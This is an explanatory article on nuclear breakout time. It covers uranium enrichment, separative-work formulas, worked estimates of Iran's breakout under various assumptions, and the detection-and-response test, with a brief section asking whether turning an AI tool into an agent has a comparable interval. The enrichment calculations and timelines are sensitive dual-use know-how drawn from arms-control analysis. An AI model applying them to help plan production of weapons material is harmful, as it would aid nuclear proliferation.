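# Breakout time: how it is calculated for nuclear weapons, and whether AI tools could have an equivalent

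## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb, starting from what it already has. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself. The term comes up most often in arguments about Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran at least a year away from one bomb's worth of material, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the figure at "probably less than one week". A state can come that close without having decided to build a weapon, because civilian and weapons uranium programmes use the same material and machines for most of the enrichment process.

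### Uranium as fuel and as explosive

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, and the other 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapons typically use about 90 percent. Specialists call uranium low-enriched below 20 percent U-235 and highly enriched above it.

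The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It feeds uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the lighter ones, which carry the U-235, collect near the centre. One centrifuge enriches the uranium very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* describes how operators therefore connect many centrifuges in long lines called cascades, where each one passes its slightly enriched stream forward to the next and its depleted stream back to the previous one.

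Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade, about 90 percent U-235, is done by the time it reaches the 4 percent used in reactor fuel. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and suppose that the plant loses none of the seven. The plant must remove about 825 atoms of U-238 to reach 4 percent, another 140 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some U-235, and engineers measure the work in a unit with its own formula, but the proportions are similar. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work of reaching 20 percent at about nine tenths of the work of reaching 90 percent.

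One tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel or, if enriched further, 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material, according to figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Five tonnes would supply roughly one bomb. Commercial plants work on a far larger scale. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, at Princeton, calculated that if the operator of a large plant rearranged one eighth of its capacity and fed that eighth with low-enriched uranium from the rest, the plant could produce enough material for 17 bombs a month.

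### What the treaty permits

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article II commits every other party not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

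Lawyers and diplomats have long disagreed about whether that right extends to enrichment. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) found that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to the technology nor specifically prohibits it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* argues against such a right on the grounds that some countries tried to write a right to the whole fuel cycle into the text and failed. It also acknowledges that senior officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly conceded the right to Iran. Despite the dispute, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all host enrichment plants, and none of them has nuclear weapons. A state that declares its material and admits inspectors can run centrifuges and stockpile the product without breaking the treaty.

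In remarks reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that the spread of enrichment technology would create about 20 more "virtual" nuclear weapons states. He later said that such states could comply with the treaty and still be a couple of months from a usable bomb, according to AFP's summary of an interview, *IAEA chief warns of new 'virtual' nuclear powers*. Breakout time is an estimate of the largest part of that interval.

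### Where the clock starts and stops

Breakout time runs from a particular day until a state would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The uranium is still a gas at that point, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses. The calculation depends on how much uranium the state holds on the starting day, how far it has already enriched that uranium, and the number and quality of centrifuges it can run. For declared sites, much of this information comes from IAEA inspectors.

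For "enough", most analysts use the IAEA's significant quantity, which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained U-235, or nearly 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. For plutonium, the other route to a bomb, it is 8 kg. The amount allows for manufacturing losses and is different from a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction. Experienced weapon states have built warheads with less, while a beginner might well need the full quantity or more. The 25 kg figure is therefore a convention, and an analyst who picks a different amount will get a different breakout time from the same centrifuges.

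Other assumptions also affect the result. The Arms Control Association reports that analysts' estimates of Iran's breakout time, based on the IAEA's June 2020 inventory, ranged from three to six months, largely because nobody outside Iran knew how well its newer centrifuges performed. Many published estimates are worst cases, which assume that the centrifuges run without trouble and the operators make no mistakes. They show how fast a state could break out if it tried but don't show whether it wants to, since every country has a breakout time, including those with no interest in a bomb.

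Breakout time covers only the production of weapons-grade material. The most common mistake is to read it as the time to a finished weapon. A state with 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium gas still has to turn it into metal, shape the metal into a core and fit the core into a working explosive device. US intelligence agencies believed before the war of June 2025 that Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb, according to sources quoted by The Express Tribune (2026). The material alone would have taken less than a week, so by that estimate a bomb would have taken at least twelve times as long.

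A deliverable arsenal would take longer still. The state's engineers would have to make a warhead small and tough enough for a missile, and they would probably want to test it. They would also want more than one, since a single untested bomb is an unreliable deterrent and invites attack. Building several requires more material and lengthens the breakout time, although a state that has already stockpiled partly enriched uranium can produce the extra material quickly. According to a November 2024 US intelligence report cited by the Congressional Research Service, Iran's stockpile would have been enough, if enriched further, for "more than a dozen nuclear weapons".

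Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute distinguishes the technical meaning of "breakout" from a legal one, breaking out of commitments under the NPT. Article X allows a party to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea left in 2003. A state could withdraw without enriching any uranium, or rush to build a bomb while still a party to the treaty. A state with a breakout time under three months could also give proper notice and produce enough material for a bomb before the notice period ended.

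### Sneak-out

Breakout time covers only a dash at sites that inspectors know about. Producing weapons material at secret sites is called sneak-out, and the historical record suggests that it is the more likely route. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their non-proliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they were obliged to report, and none had openly seized declared material that was under inspection. US intelligence agencies also judged that Iran would be more likely to use covert facilities than declared ones.

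Acton concluded that the American focus on breakout was misplaced and that negotiators should trade centrifuge limits for more intrusive inspection. The count of six only partly supports him. By his own account, states avoid declared sites because the IAEA watches them so well. A long breakout time also helps make a dash at those sites unattractive. If negotiators stopped caring about the declared route, it might become the easier one. His evidence does show that a breakout estimate covers only one of at least two routes. Outsiders don't know how many centrifuges a hidden plant has or when they started, so they can't calculate a breakout time for it.

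A state can also combine the paths. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, describes how a state could make low-enriched uranium openly at a known plant, then move it to an undeclared one to finish enriching it. The hidden plant can be small because most of the enrichment work is already done by then.

### Detection, response and the test they set

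Governments care about breakout time because they hope to act before it runs out. The idea goes back to 1946, when a group of American advisers proposed international ownership of the plants needed to make bombs. In the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they argued that a nation seizing such plants would clearly signal warlike intent and leave other nations in a position to act. That April the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists on a related interval, the time a state would need to make bombs from "denatured" material. Such material has been deliberately mixed with an isotope that spoils it for bombs. The scientists thought a state would probably need one to three years to build plants that could undo the mixing and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they were also worried about sneak-out, and thought it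 unwise to rely on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plants already existed.

In its modern form the test is a simple inequality:

**breakout time > detection time + response time**

Detection time runs from the start of the dash until someone outside the country establishes that it is happening. Response time is how long other governments then need to stop it through diplomacy, sanctions or force. Breakout time minus detection time gives the response window, the time left to act before the dash succeeds.

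Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a breakout time of 26 weeks, that inspectors would need 6 weeks to detect a dash, and that other governments would then need 14 weeks to stop it. The response window is 20 weeks, 6 more than the governments need. If the state enlarges its stock of enriched uranium until its breakout time falls to 16 weeks, the window shrinks to 10 weeks, which is 4 too few. Inspectors could make the window long enough again by installing instruments that cut detection to 1 week, which would extend it to 15 weeks. If the state instead keeps its original breakout time of 26 weeks but finds a way to hide the dash for 14 weeks, the window is 12 weeks and the response comes 2 weeks late.

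Whether a breakout time is long or short depends on how long detection and response would take, and those estimates are less certain than the breakout time itself. In the Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen estimated that the IAEA would detect an unconcealed violation within about two weeks, and that its governing board would need another one or two weeks to take formal action. If the violation were concealed, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which pick up stray traces of uranium. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round, with Iran's explanations, probably another month. He also described "creep-out", in which a state exceeds its limits a little at a time. Each step shortens the breakout time, but no single step is serious enough to trigger a response.

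### The IAEA's conversion time

The IAEA has a related measure called conversion time, which is the time required to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA glossary lists 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for compounds such as oxides, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which still needs enriching. The agency uses these ranges to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. It assumes that the state has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device, and it leaves out transport and final assembly. The ranges are the same for every country, whereas breakout time depends on one state's centrifuges and stocks on a particular date.

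### From AI tool to AI agent

Some AI systems may also be a short step from something that regulators would treat differently. An AI tool answers requests and leaves people to choose and carry out actions, like a chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using the result of each to pick the next. The same model can serve as either, and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, may be identical in both cases. The difference is often the harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it. Turning a tool into an agent could therefore take months of engineering or one afternoon. Could anyone measure that time as analysts measure breakout time, from a stated starting point to a stated level of ability, and compare it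 with the time a regulator would need to notice and act?

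## Calculating how long enrichment takes

To estimate a breakout time for uranium, an analyst works through five steps:

1. Fix the target: how many kilograms of uranium the state needs, and at what enrichment.
2. List the uranium it already has by enrichment level, leaving out material that it couldn't feed into centrifuges quickly.
3. Add up the capacity of the centrifuges it could run.
4. Compute the work needed to turn the stock into the target.
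5. Divide the work by the capacity, and add the time needed to prepare the machines.

The standard unit of enrichment work is the separative work unit (SWU), and a plant's capacity is measured in SWU per year. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU per year does 2,500 SWU of work in six months. Only the fourth step needs a special formula, which is easy to apply in a spreadsheet. The other steps need judgement, and most disagreements between published estimates come from those steps.

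### The formulas

An enrichment plant takes in feed and turns out product, the enriched part, and tails, the depleted remainder. Write F, P and T for the mass of uranium in the feed, product and tails, in kilograms. Write xf, xp and xt for the share of U-235 in each, as a fraction, so that 90 percent is 0.9. Uranium doesn't vanish inside the plant, and neither does U-235, which gives two equations:

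**F = P + T**

**F·xf = P·xp + T·xt**

Together they fix how much feed the plant needs for each kilogram of product:

**F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)**

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the example of a plant that enriches natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent U-235, into reactor fuel with 3 percent. If the plant leaves 0.2 percent in the tails, it needs 5.5 kg of feed for each kilogram of fuel. The operator can choose to leave less U-235 in the tails, which saves feed but takes more separative work.

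The physicist Paul Dirac found a way to measure that work in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. He gave every mixture of isotopes a value that depends on how far they have separated. For one kilogram the value is

**V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))**

where x is the share of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. A half-and-half mixture has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture gets closer to pure U-235 or to pure U-238. Tails therefore have a high value even though hardly anyone wants them, because V measures separation and has nothing to do with usefulness. It is 4.87 for natural uranium, 5.77 for tails at 0.3 percent and 1.76 for uranium at 90 percent.

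Separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

**SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)**

V is a pure number, so the answer is in kilograms, which some authors write as "kg SWU". According to the MIT note, this quantity is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and equipment required. In an ideal cascade, streams of different enrichment never mix. Real cascades mix them to some extent, which undoes part of the work, so a real plant takes longer than the formula implies.

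### One bomb's worth from four starting points

The base case is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent, which contains the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235, with tails of 0.3 percent. If the feed is natural uranium, F/P is (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218. The plant needs about 6,070 kg of feed and leaves about 6,040 kg of tails. The product has a value of 49, the tails 34,856 and the feed 29,541. The work is 49 + 34,856 − 29,541, or about 5,360 SWU. Because this is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, rounding before the last step can noticeably change the result.

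Repeating the calculation with feed that the state has already enriched gives these results:

| Starting material | Feed needed (kg of uranium) | Work remaining (SWU) | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,070 | 5,360 | none |
| 3.67% | 740 | 1,920 | 64% |
| 20% | 127 | 510 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 126 | 98% |

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 3,440 SWU, going from there to 20 percent takes another 1,400, and going from 20 to 90 percent takes only 510. As in the earlier example with 1,000 atoms, the plant discards most of the uranium early. It starts with about six tonnes and has only 127 kg left to process at 20 percent.

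### Reproducing the 2015 deal's year

The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 working first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The US government calculated that a breakout under those limits would take 12 months, and the formulas above give a similar figure.

The 300 kg is the weight of the gas, which is about a third fluorine and contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* spells out this conversion, which is easy to miss. One bomb's worth takes 740 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, so Iran would first have had to make another 537 kg from natural uranium, which takes 2,500 SWU at about 4.66 SWU per kilogram. Raising the full 740 kg to 90 percent takes another 1,920 SWU, for a total of about 4,400 SWU.

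An IR-1 produces roughly 0.8 to 1.0 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them produce between 4,050 and 5,060 SWU a year. Dividing 4,400 SWU by those capacities gives 10.5 to 13 months. Round numbers make the calculation even quicker. In the Washington Institute fact sheet, Olli Heinonen estimated that one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU to produce from natural uranium. About 5,000 machines, each producing 1 SWU a year, would finish that in a year.

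The close match with the official figure is partly luck. The simple division assumes that Iran would add no centrifuges during a breakout, which makes the answer too long, but it also assumes ideal cascades that need no preparation, which makes it too short. *Coming Up Short*, an analysis of what a new deal with Iran could achieve, uses a fuller model. The model starts with 5,000 SWU of annual capacity and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and adds two cascades of about 170 IR-1s every month. Iran would have 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium after seven months and could enrich it to 90 percent in just under two more. Reconfiguring the cascades brings the total closer to a year. The model counts the 300 kg as if it were all uranium, and correcting that adds about half a month.

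The most important assumption was that Iran would leave about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage. It had dismantled these newer, much faster machines under the deal. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), the 12-month figure depended on this assumption. If Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms, which this Washington research group thought likely, the time dropped to seven months. Albright and Burkhard, who also work there, later estimated seven to eight months with the IR-2ms, against 12.4 with IR-1s alone.

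A rough calculation confirms the size of the effect. Suppose the IR-2m machines take three months to install and then produce 3.6 SWU a year each. In those three months, 5,060 IR-1s producing 1.0 SWU a year each complete about 1,270 of the 4,400 SWU needed. Together, the two models then produce about 720 SWU a month and finish the rest in a little over four months. The total is about 7.4 months, or 8.3 if the IR-1s produce only 0.8 SWU a year each.

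### Five bombs from a secret plant

The same method can be used for a hidden plant that may not exist. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimated how quickly Iran could make material for five weapons at a secret site. It assumed the site would have 3,132 centrifuges because Iran had originally built its Fordow plant in secret to hold about that number. These centrifuges would fill roughly twice the area of a professional hockey rink.

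For capacity, it assumed 1,392 IR-2m and 1,044 IR-4 centrifuges producing 4 SWU a year each, and 696 IR-6 centrifuges producing 6.6. That comes to about 14,340 SWU a year, or 39.3 a day. The target was 20 kg of uranium at 90 percent for each weapon, 100 kg in all, with tails of 0.3 percent. These are its results for that plant and for one half the size:

| Feed | Uranium needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days, 3,132 machines | Days, 1,566 machines |
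|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to" 60% | 167 | 560.5 | 15 | 29 |
| "Up to" 5% | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 | 305 |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 | 992 |

The formulas reproduce all three work figures with the same inputs. The IAEA describes Iran's stock as enriched "up to" 60 percent, so Iran Watch cautiously treated it as 54 percent, and the 5 percent stock as 4.5 percent. At 54 percent, each kilogram of product takes 1.67 kg of feed and 5.6 SWU. A hundred kilograms of product therefore takes 560 SWU. Dividing by 39.3 SWU per day gives 14.3 days, which Iran Watch rounded up to 15. If all the feed were at 60 percent, enrichment would take 12 days.

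Halving the size of the plant adds two weeks to Iran's enrichment time if it starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, and 16 months if it starts with natural uranium. A state that holds highly enriched material can therefore use a much smaller, better hidden plant. It could also divide the centrifuges between sites. One plant of 1,044 centrifuges would need 45 days with 60 percent feed, and two such plants working at once would need 23.

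Iran Watch's 15-day figure starts when the plant is ready to run, so it leaves out the time needed to build the plant and to install and prepare the centrifuges. Iran would also have to recover at least 167 kg of its 60 percent enriched uranium. Some of that uranium may lie under rubble, and inspectors have not been able to verify any of it since the strikes. The figure is a useful limit on how fast the last stage could go, but it is a poor guide to the total time Iran would need, including these earlier steps.

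### Changing one input at a time

A former US nuclear security official compared the inputs to sliders in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* If one moves toward a faster breakout, moving another the opposite way can keep the total time the same. Some inputs change the breakout time much more than others. The next table starts from the 2015 limits, with each IR-1 producing 0.9 SWU a year, and changes one thing in each row.

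| Change | Work (SWU) | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 27.8 kg, 203 kg of uranium in stock, 0.3% tails | 4,420 | 11.6 |
| Target of 25 kg | 3,880 | 10.2 |
| Target of 20 kg | 2,910 | 7.7 |
| Target of 16 kg | 2,140 | 5.6 |
| Each machine produces 0.8 SWU a year | 4,420 | 13.1 |
| Each machine produces 1.0 SWU a year | 4,420 | 10.5 |
| One machine in ten breaks at the start | 4,420 | 12.9 |
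| Two weeks to reconfigure the cascades | 4,420 | 12.1 |
| No usable stockpile | 5,360 | 14.1 |
| Tails of 0.4% | 3,940 | 10.4 |
| Five bombs | 25,900 | 68 |

**Target quantity.** Analysts disagree about how much uranium a first bomb would need. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), an Iran Watch estimate from just before the strikes, assumes a finished core of 16 kg, the amount in a design that has circulated on the nuclear black market. An allowance for manufacturing losses brings the total to 20 kg. Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. This is about 10 percent less than the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kg counting only the U-235.

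Lowering the target reduces the time by a larger percentage, because the existing stock then supplies a larger share of what Iran needs. Cutting the target by 42 percent, from 27.8 kg to 16 kg, cuts the time by more than half. Estimates for the Fordow plant in *The Iranian Nuclear Program* (Zarif, 2012) follow the same pattern, with 4.3 months for 25 kg and 1.9 months for 15 kg.

The amount of uranium assumed per weapon also changes how many bombs a stockpile could make. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. At Iran Watch's figure of 33.4 kg per weapon, the same material would be enough for 13.

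Breakout time also depends on the enrichment level required. In 2022 Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium passed 43 kg, which contains slightly more than 25 kg of U-235, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* declared that no time remained. The IAEA's significant quantity covers any highly enriched uranium, so by that definition Iran already had one. An analyst who required 90 percent would have calculated that Iran still needed 126 SWU. Neither answer is a mistake. Iran Watch notes that 60 percent uranium could work in a gun-type weapon, a simpler but heavier design like the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

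**Output per machine.** Iran doesn't let inspectors examine the inner workings of its centrifuges, so outsiders mostly infer their output. They take the amount of enriched uranium that the IAEA reports, compute the work needed to make it, and divide by the number of machines. More is known about the IR-1, which has a long public record. The United States also reportedly ran its own cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association.

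Even so, published figures for the IR-1 vary by more than a factor of two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, written when little was known about Fordow, used about 0.5 SWU a year. *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) gives a US figure of 0.9 to 1.0 and an Iranian figure of 0.66. It also quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, as saying that IR-1s yield "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. He was presumably counting in kilograms of gas, which would make the figure about 1.3 in kilograms of uranium.

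Under the 2015 limits, an output of 0.5 SWU gives a breakout time of 21 months, 0.66 gives 16, and 1.3 gives 8. Heinonen and Henderson concluded from Salehi's remark that the true breakout time could be seven or eight months. But "less than 2" is an upper limit on output, so their figure is better read as the shortest time consistent with what he said.

Estimates for the newer machines are less certain. Published figures for the IR-2m range from 3 to 5 SWU a year. Albright and Burkhard use 3.6, based on IAEA data from a working cascade. Iran says the IR-6 produces about 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6, which they calculated from an arrangement at Fordow in 2022, where two cascades of IR-6s supplied uranium enriched to 5 percent to a group of IR-1s. Each IR-6 had to produce at least 6.6 SWU a year to supply the IR-1s fast enough.

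If an estimate includes no set-up time, breakout time is inversely proportional to both the number of centrifuges and the output of each one. In *Correcting the Record*, a paper disputing other analysts' breakout scenarios, a secret plant with about 3,000 centrifuges needs 2.5 to 3.6 months if each produces 2 separative work units (SWU) a year, and 3.3 to 4.8 months if each produces 1.5 SWU. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, with only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges to break out in four weeks.

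A state that installs centrifuges during the breakout enriches faster as it adds them, so the rate of installation can matter more than the number it starts with. *Coming Up Short* recalculates breakout time under the 2015 limits with six new cascades a month instead of two, and centrifuges producing 6 SWU each. The total falls from about a year to four or five months. It rises to only six or seven months if Iran starts with no centrifuges or enriched uranium. This assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can build them that quickly, and since the strikes nobody outside Iran knows whether it can.

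**Time to reconfigure.** A cascade built to make reactor fuel isn't arranged for making weapons-grade uranium. Operators can change the piping between centrifuges, or link cascades so that each raises the enrichment further. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network passed Iran a four-step process that enriches natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, to 60 and finally to weapons grade.

An apparently quasi-official Iranian study estimated that the delay would be at least six months. Albright and Stricker replied in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* that the whole changeover would take weeks, and that Iran's own nuclear officials had talked of reconnecting cascades in about a day.

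Most published estimates don't show this delay separately. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022), a brief arguing against a return to the 2015 deal (officially the JCPOA), is an exception. It allows three weeks to reinstall stored machines, 15 to produce enough 3.67 percent uranium, two to reconfigure, 4.7 to reach 20 percent and 1.5 to reach 90 percent, and gives the total as 6.5 months. Because the steps are listed, a reader can see that they add up to 26.2 weeks, or about six calendar months, so Misztal and Ruhe seem to have counted four weeks to a month.

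Lincy and Milhollin estimate that by May 2025 Iran's main plants could produce about 130 SWU a day. Producing one significant quantity from 60 percent feed takes 126 SWU, so the enrichment itself would have taken about a day. Two weeks of preparation would hardly matter in a breakout that takes a year, but Iran's breakout time now depended almost entirely on how long the operators needed to prepare. That is also the hardest part for outsiders to estimate.

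Centrifuges spin very fast and sometimes fail, especially when operators change how they run them. If one in ten breaks at the start of a breakout and nobody replaces it, the remaining machines take about 11 percent longer. Dividing a plant's total production by all its installed machines gives an output per centrifuge that already includes the effect of broken ones, so adjusting for breakage again would count the same failures twice. Albright and Stricker found this kind of error in the Iranian study, which allowed for inefficiency in each centrifuge's output and then also raised the work for one bomb from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU.

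**Usable stockpile.** Uranium helps in a breakout only if Iran can feed it into its centrifuges. By August 2013 Iran had produced 372 kg of near-20 percent uranium, but it had converted or was about to convert 185 kg of that into solid oxide for reactor fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran*, turning the oxide back into gas would take as little as one or two weeks, but Iran might lose up to 60 percent of the material. An analyst could reasonably count all, some or none of the oxide.

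The estimate also depends on what a country plans to do with its enriched uranium. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace* reports that the Institute's shortest estimates in 2012, 2 to 2.3 months, relied on gas enriched to nearly 20 percent that Iran intended to convert. Very weakly enriched uranium may not be worth the effort of using. Albright and Burkhard excluded everything below 2 percent because Iran would have had to modify its cascades to use it.

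If the feed is natural uranium, five bombs take five times as long as one. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that 3,000 IR-2m machines would need four months for the first and a year and eight months for all five. With a mixed stockpile, a state would use its most enriched uranium first, so later bombs would take longer. The 440.9 kg that Iran held in June 2025 would yield ten significant quantities with about 1,260 SWU of work in total. Its 20 percent uranium would yield two more at about 510 SWU each. Iran would then have to use its 5 percent stock, where a single significant quantity takes about 1,660 SWU, more than the first ten together.

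A state can enrich uranium faster by using more feed and leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If it starts with 60 percent enriched uranium and leaves tails at 20 percent instead of 0.3 percent, it needs 62 SWU instead of 126 to produce a significant quantity, and only about 16 percent more feed. It also keeps the 21 kg of 20 percent tails and can enrich them later.

At low enrichments, the saving is smaller and requires more feed. Richard Garwin, who designed the first test of a hydrogen weapon, made a spreadsheet that applies the formulas above, and the Washington Institute published it with examples at 0.4 percent tails. Enriching natural uranium takes 170.4 SWU per kilogram of product at 0.4 percent tails, compared with 192.9 at 0.3 percent. The work falls by 12 percent, but the plant needs a third more natural uranium. Two analysts who choose different tails can therefore correctly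 report different amounts of work for the same bomb.

### Why published estimates differed

In October 2013 the Institute estimated that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, when the usual estimate was two to three months. The shorter time would require Iran to use its entire stock of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent, according to the estimate as quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

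That condition explains most of the gap. Iran had about 18,000 IR-1s installed, which at 0.8 SWU a year each could do 1,200 SWU a month. Reaching a target of 25 kg takes about 460 SWU, or less than two weeks, from 20 percent feed, and about 1,780 SWU, or six and a half weeks, from 3.5 percent feed. Adding two weeks for setup brings the totals to just under one month and just under two months, roughly matching the Institute's results. After the interim deal of November 2013, under which Iran diluted or converted its 20 percent gas, the Institute raised its minimum estimate to between 1.9 and 2.2 months.

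The rest of the difference comes from how many machines are counted. Only about 10,000 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium, and counting only those gives just over three months with 3.5 percent feed. Including the idle machines is also defensible, depending on how quickly the analyst thinks Iran could have started them.

The Iranian study mentioned above estimated at least 18 months. Albright and Stricker took its own figures and changed one assumption at a time, which makes their paper a good model for anyone who has to reconcile two estimates:

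- The study used 10,000 SWU for one bomb and 9,000 centrifuges with a combined output of 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year, which gives 12 to 18 months. Removing the double-counted losses brings the work down to 6,000 SWU and the time to 6.7–10.5 months.
- It started from natural uranium, although Iran had plenty at 3.5 percent. Starting from there cuts the work to about a third, and the time to 2.2–3.5 months.
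- It counted only half of the installed IR-1s. Counting them all halves the time again, to 1.1–1.8 months.
- Adding some weeks to reconfigure the cascades gives two to three months.

Iran and its critics agreed on the physics and used the same unit and broadly similar figures for the IR-1 centrifuge, but their estimates were more than a year apart. The critics' paper is weak in one respect, because it assumes that all the idle centrifuges would work as well as the others. Without that assumption, the estimate is still a few months. The Iranian study's estimate of 18 months depends mainly on leaving out uranium that Iran demonstrably had.

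Analysts sometimes disagreed about the enrichment process itself. In 2011 Greg Jones estimated two months, assuming that Iran would pass uranium through the same cascades in repeated batches. The Institute called his calculations unreliable and kept its own estimate of six months.

Estimates in mid-2020 ranged from three to six months, largely because of uncertainty about Iran's newer centrifuges. The Arms Control Association also attributed the range to outsiders not knowing the exact enrichment level of Iran's uranium stock. Iran was then running about 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and had more than a tonne of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent.

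Ordinary differences in assumptions produce nearly the same range, even if one ignores the newer machines. The estimate is 2.9 months with a target of 25 kg, feed at 4.5 percent and an output of 1.0 SWU per IR-1. It rises to about 5.5 months with a target of 27.8 kg, feed at 3.5 percent, an output of 0.8 SWU per IR-1 and three weeks to set up.

### Worst cases and best estimates

Analysts who agree on every input can still publish different figures because they are estimating different things. Iran Watch gives a minimum theoretical time, in which every centrifuge runs continuously at its assumed output. A real breakout would probably take longer.

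Albright and Burkhard aim for a "credible worst-case estimate", the shortest time Iran could realistically achieve. This allows for breakage and inefficient cascades, but not for every problem Iran's programme has had. Their calculator corrects the ideal formula using computer simulations of Iranian cascades, which the Institute developed with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia.

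For a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges and 3.5 percent feed, their calculator gives 3.1 months, including two weeks to set up. Without set-up time, it gives about 2.6 months, about a third longer than the 2.0 months or so from the uncorrected formula at 0.3 percent tails. The simulations cover particular machines and layouts, so someone estimating another country's breakout time couldn't simply add a third.

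A best estimate would be the time Iran would most probably need. It would have to account for possible technical trouble, sabotage and inexperience, and would normally be longer than a credible worst case. Albright and Burkhard decline to give a best estimate because, they say, Iran's programme was changing too quickly and too much of it was secret. A government deciding whether it could respond in time is safer using the credible worst case, because a response planned around the average would come too late in roughly half of all cases. But it shouldn't describe that figure as a forecast.

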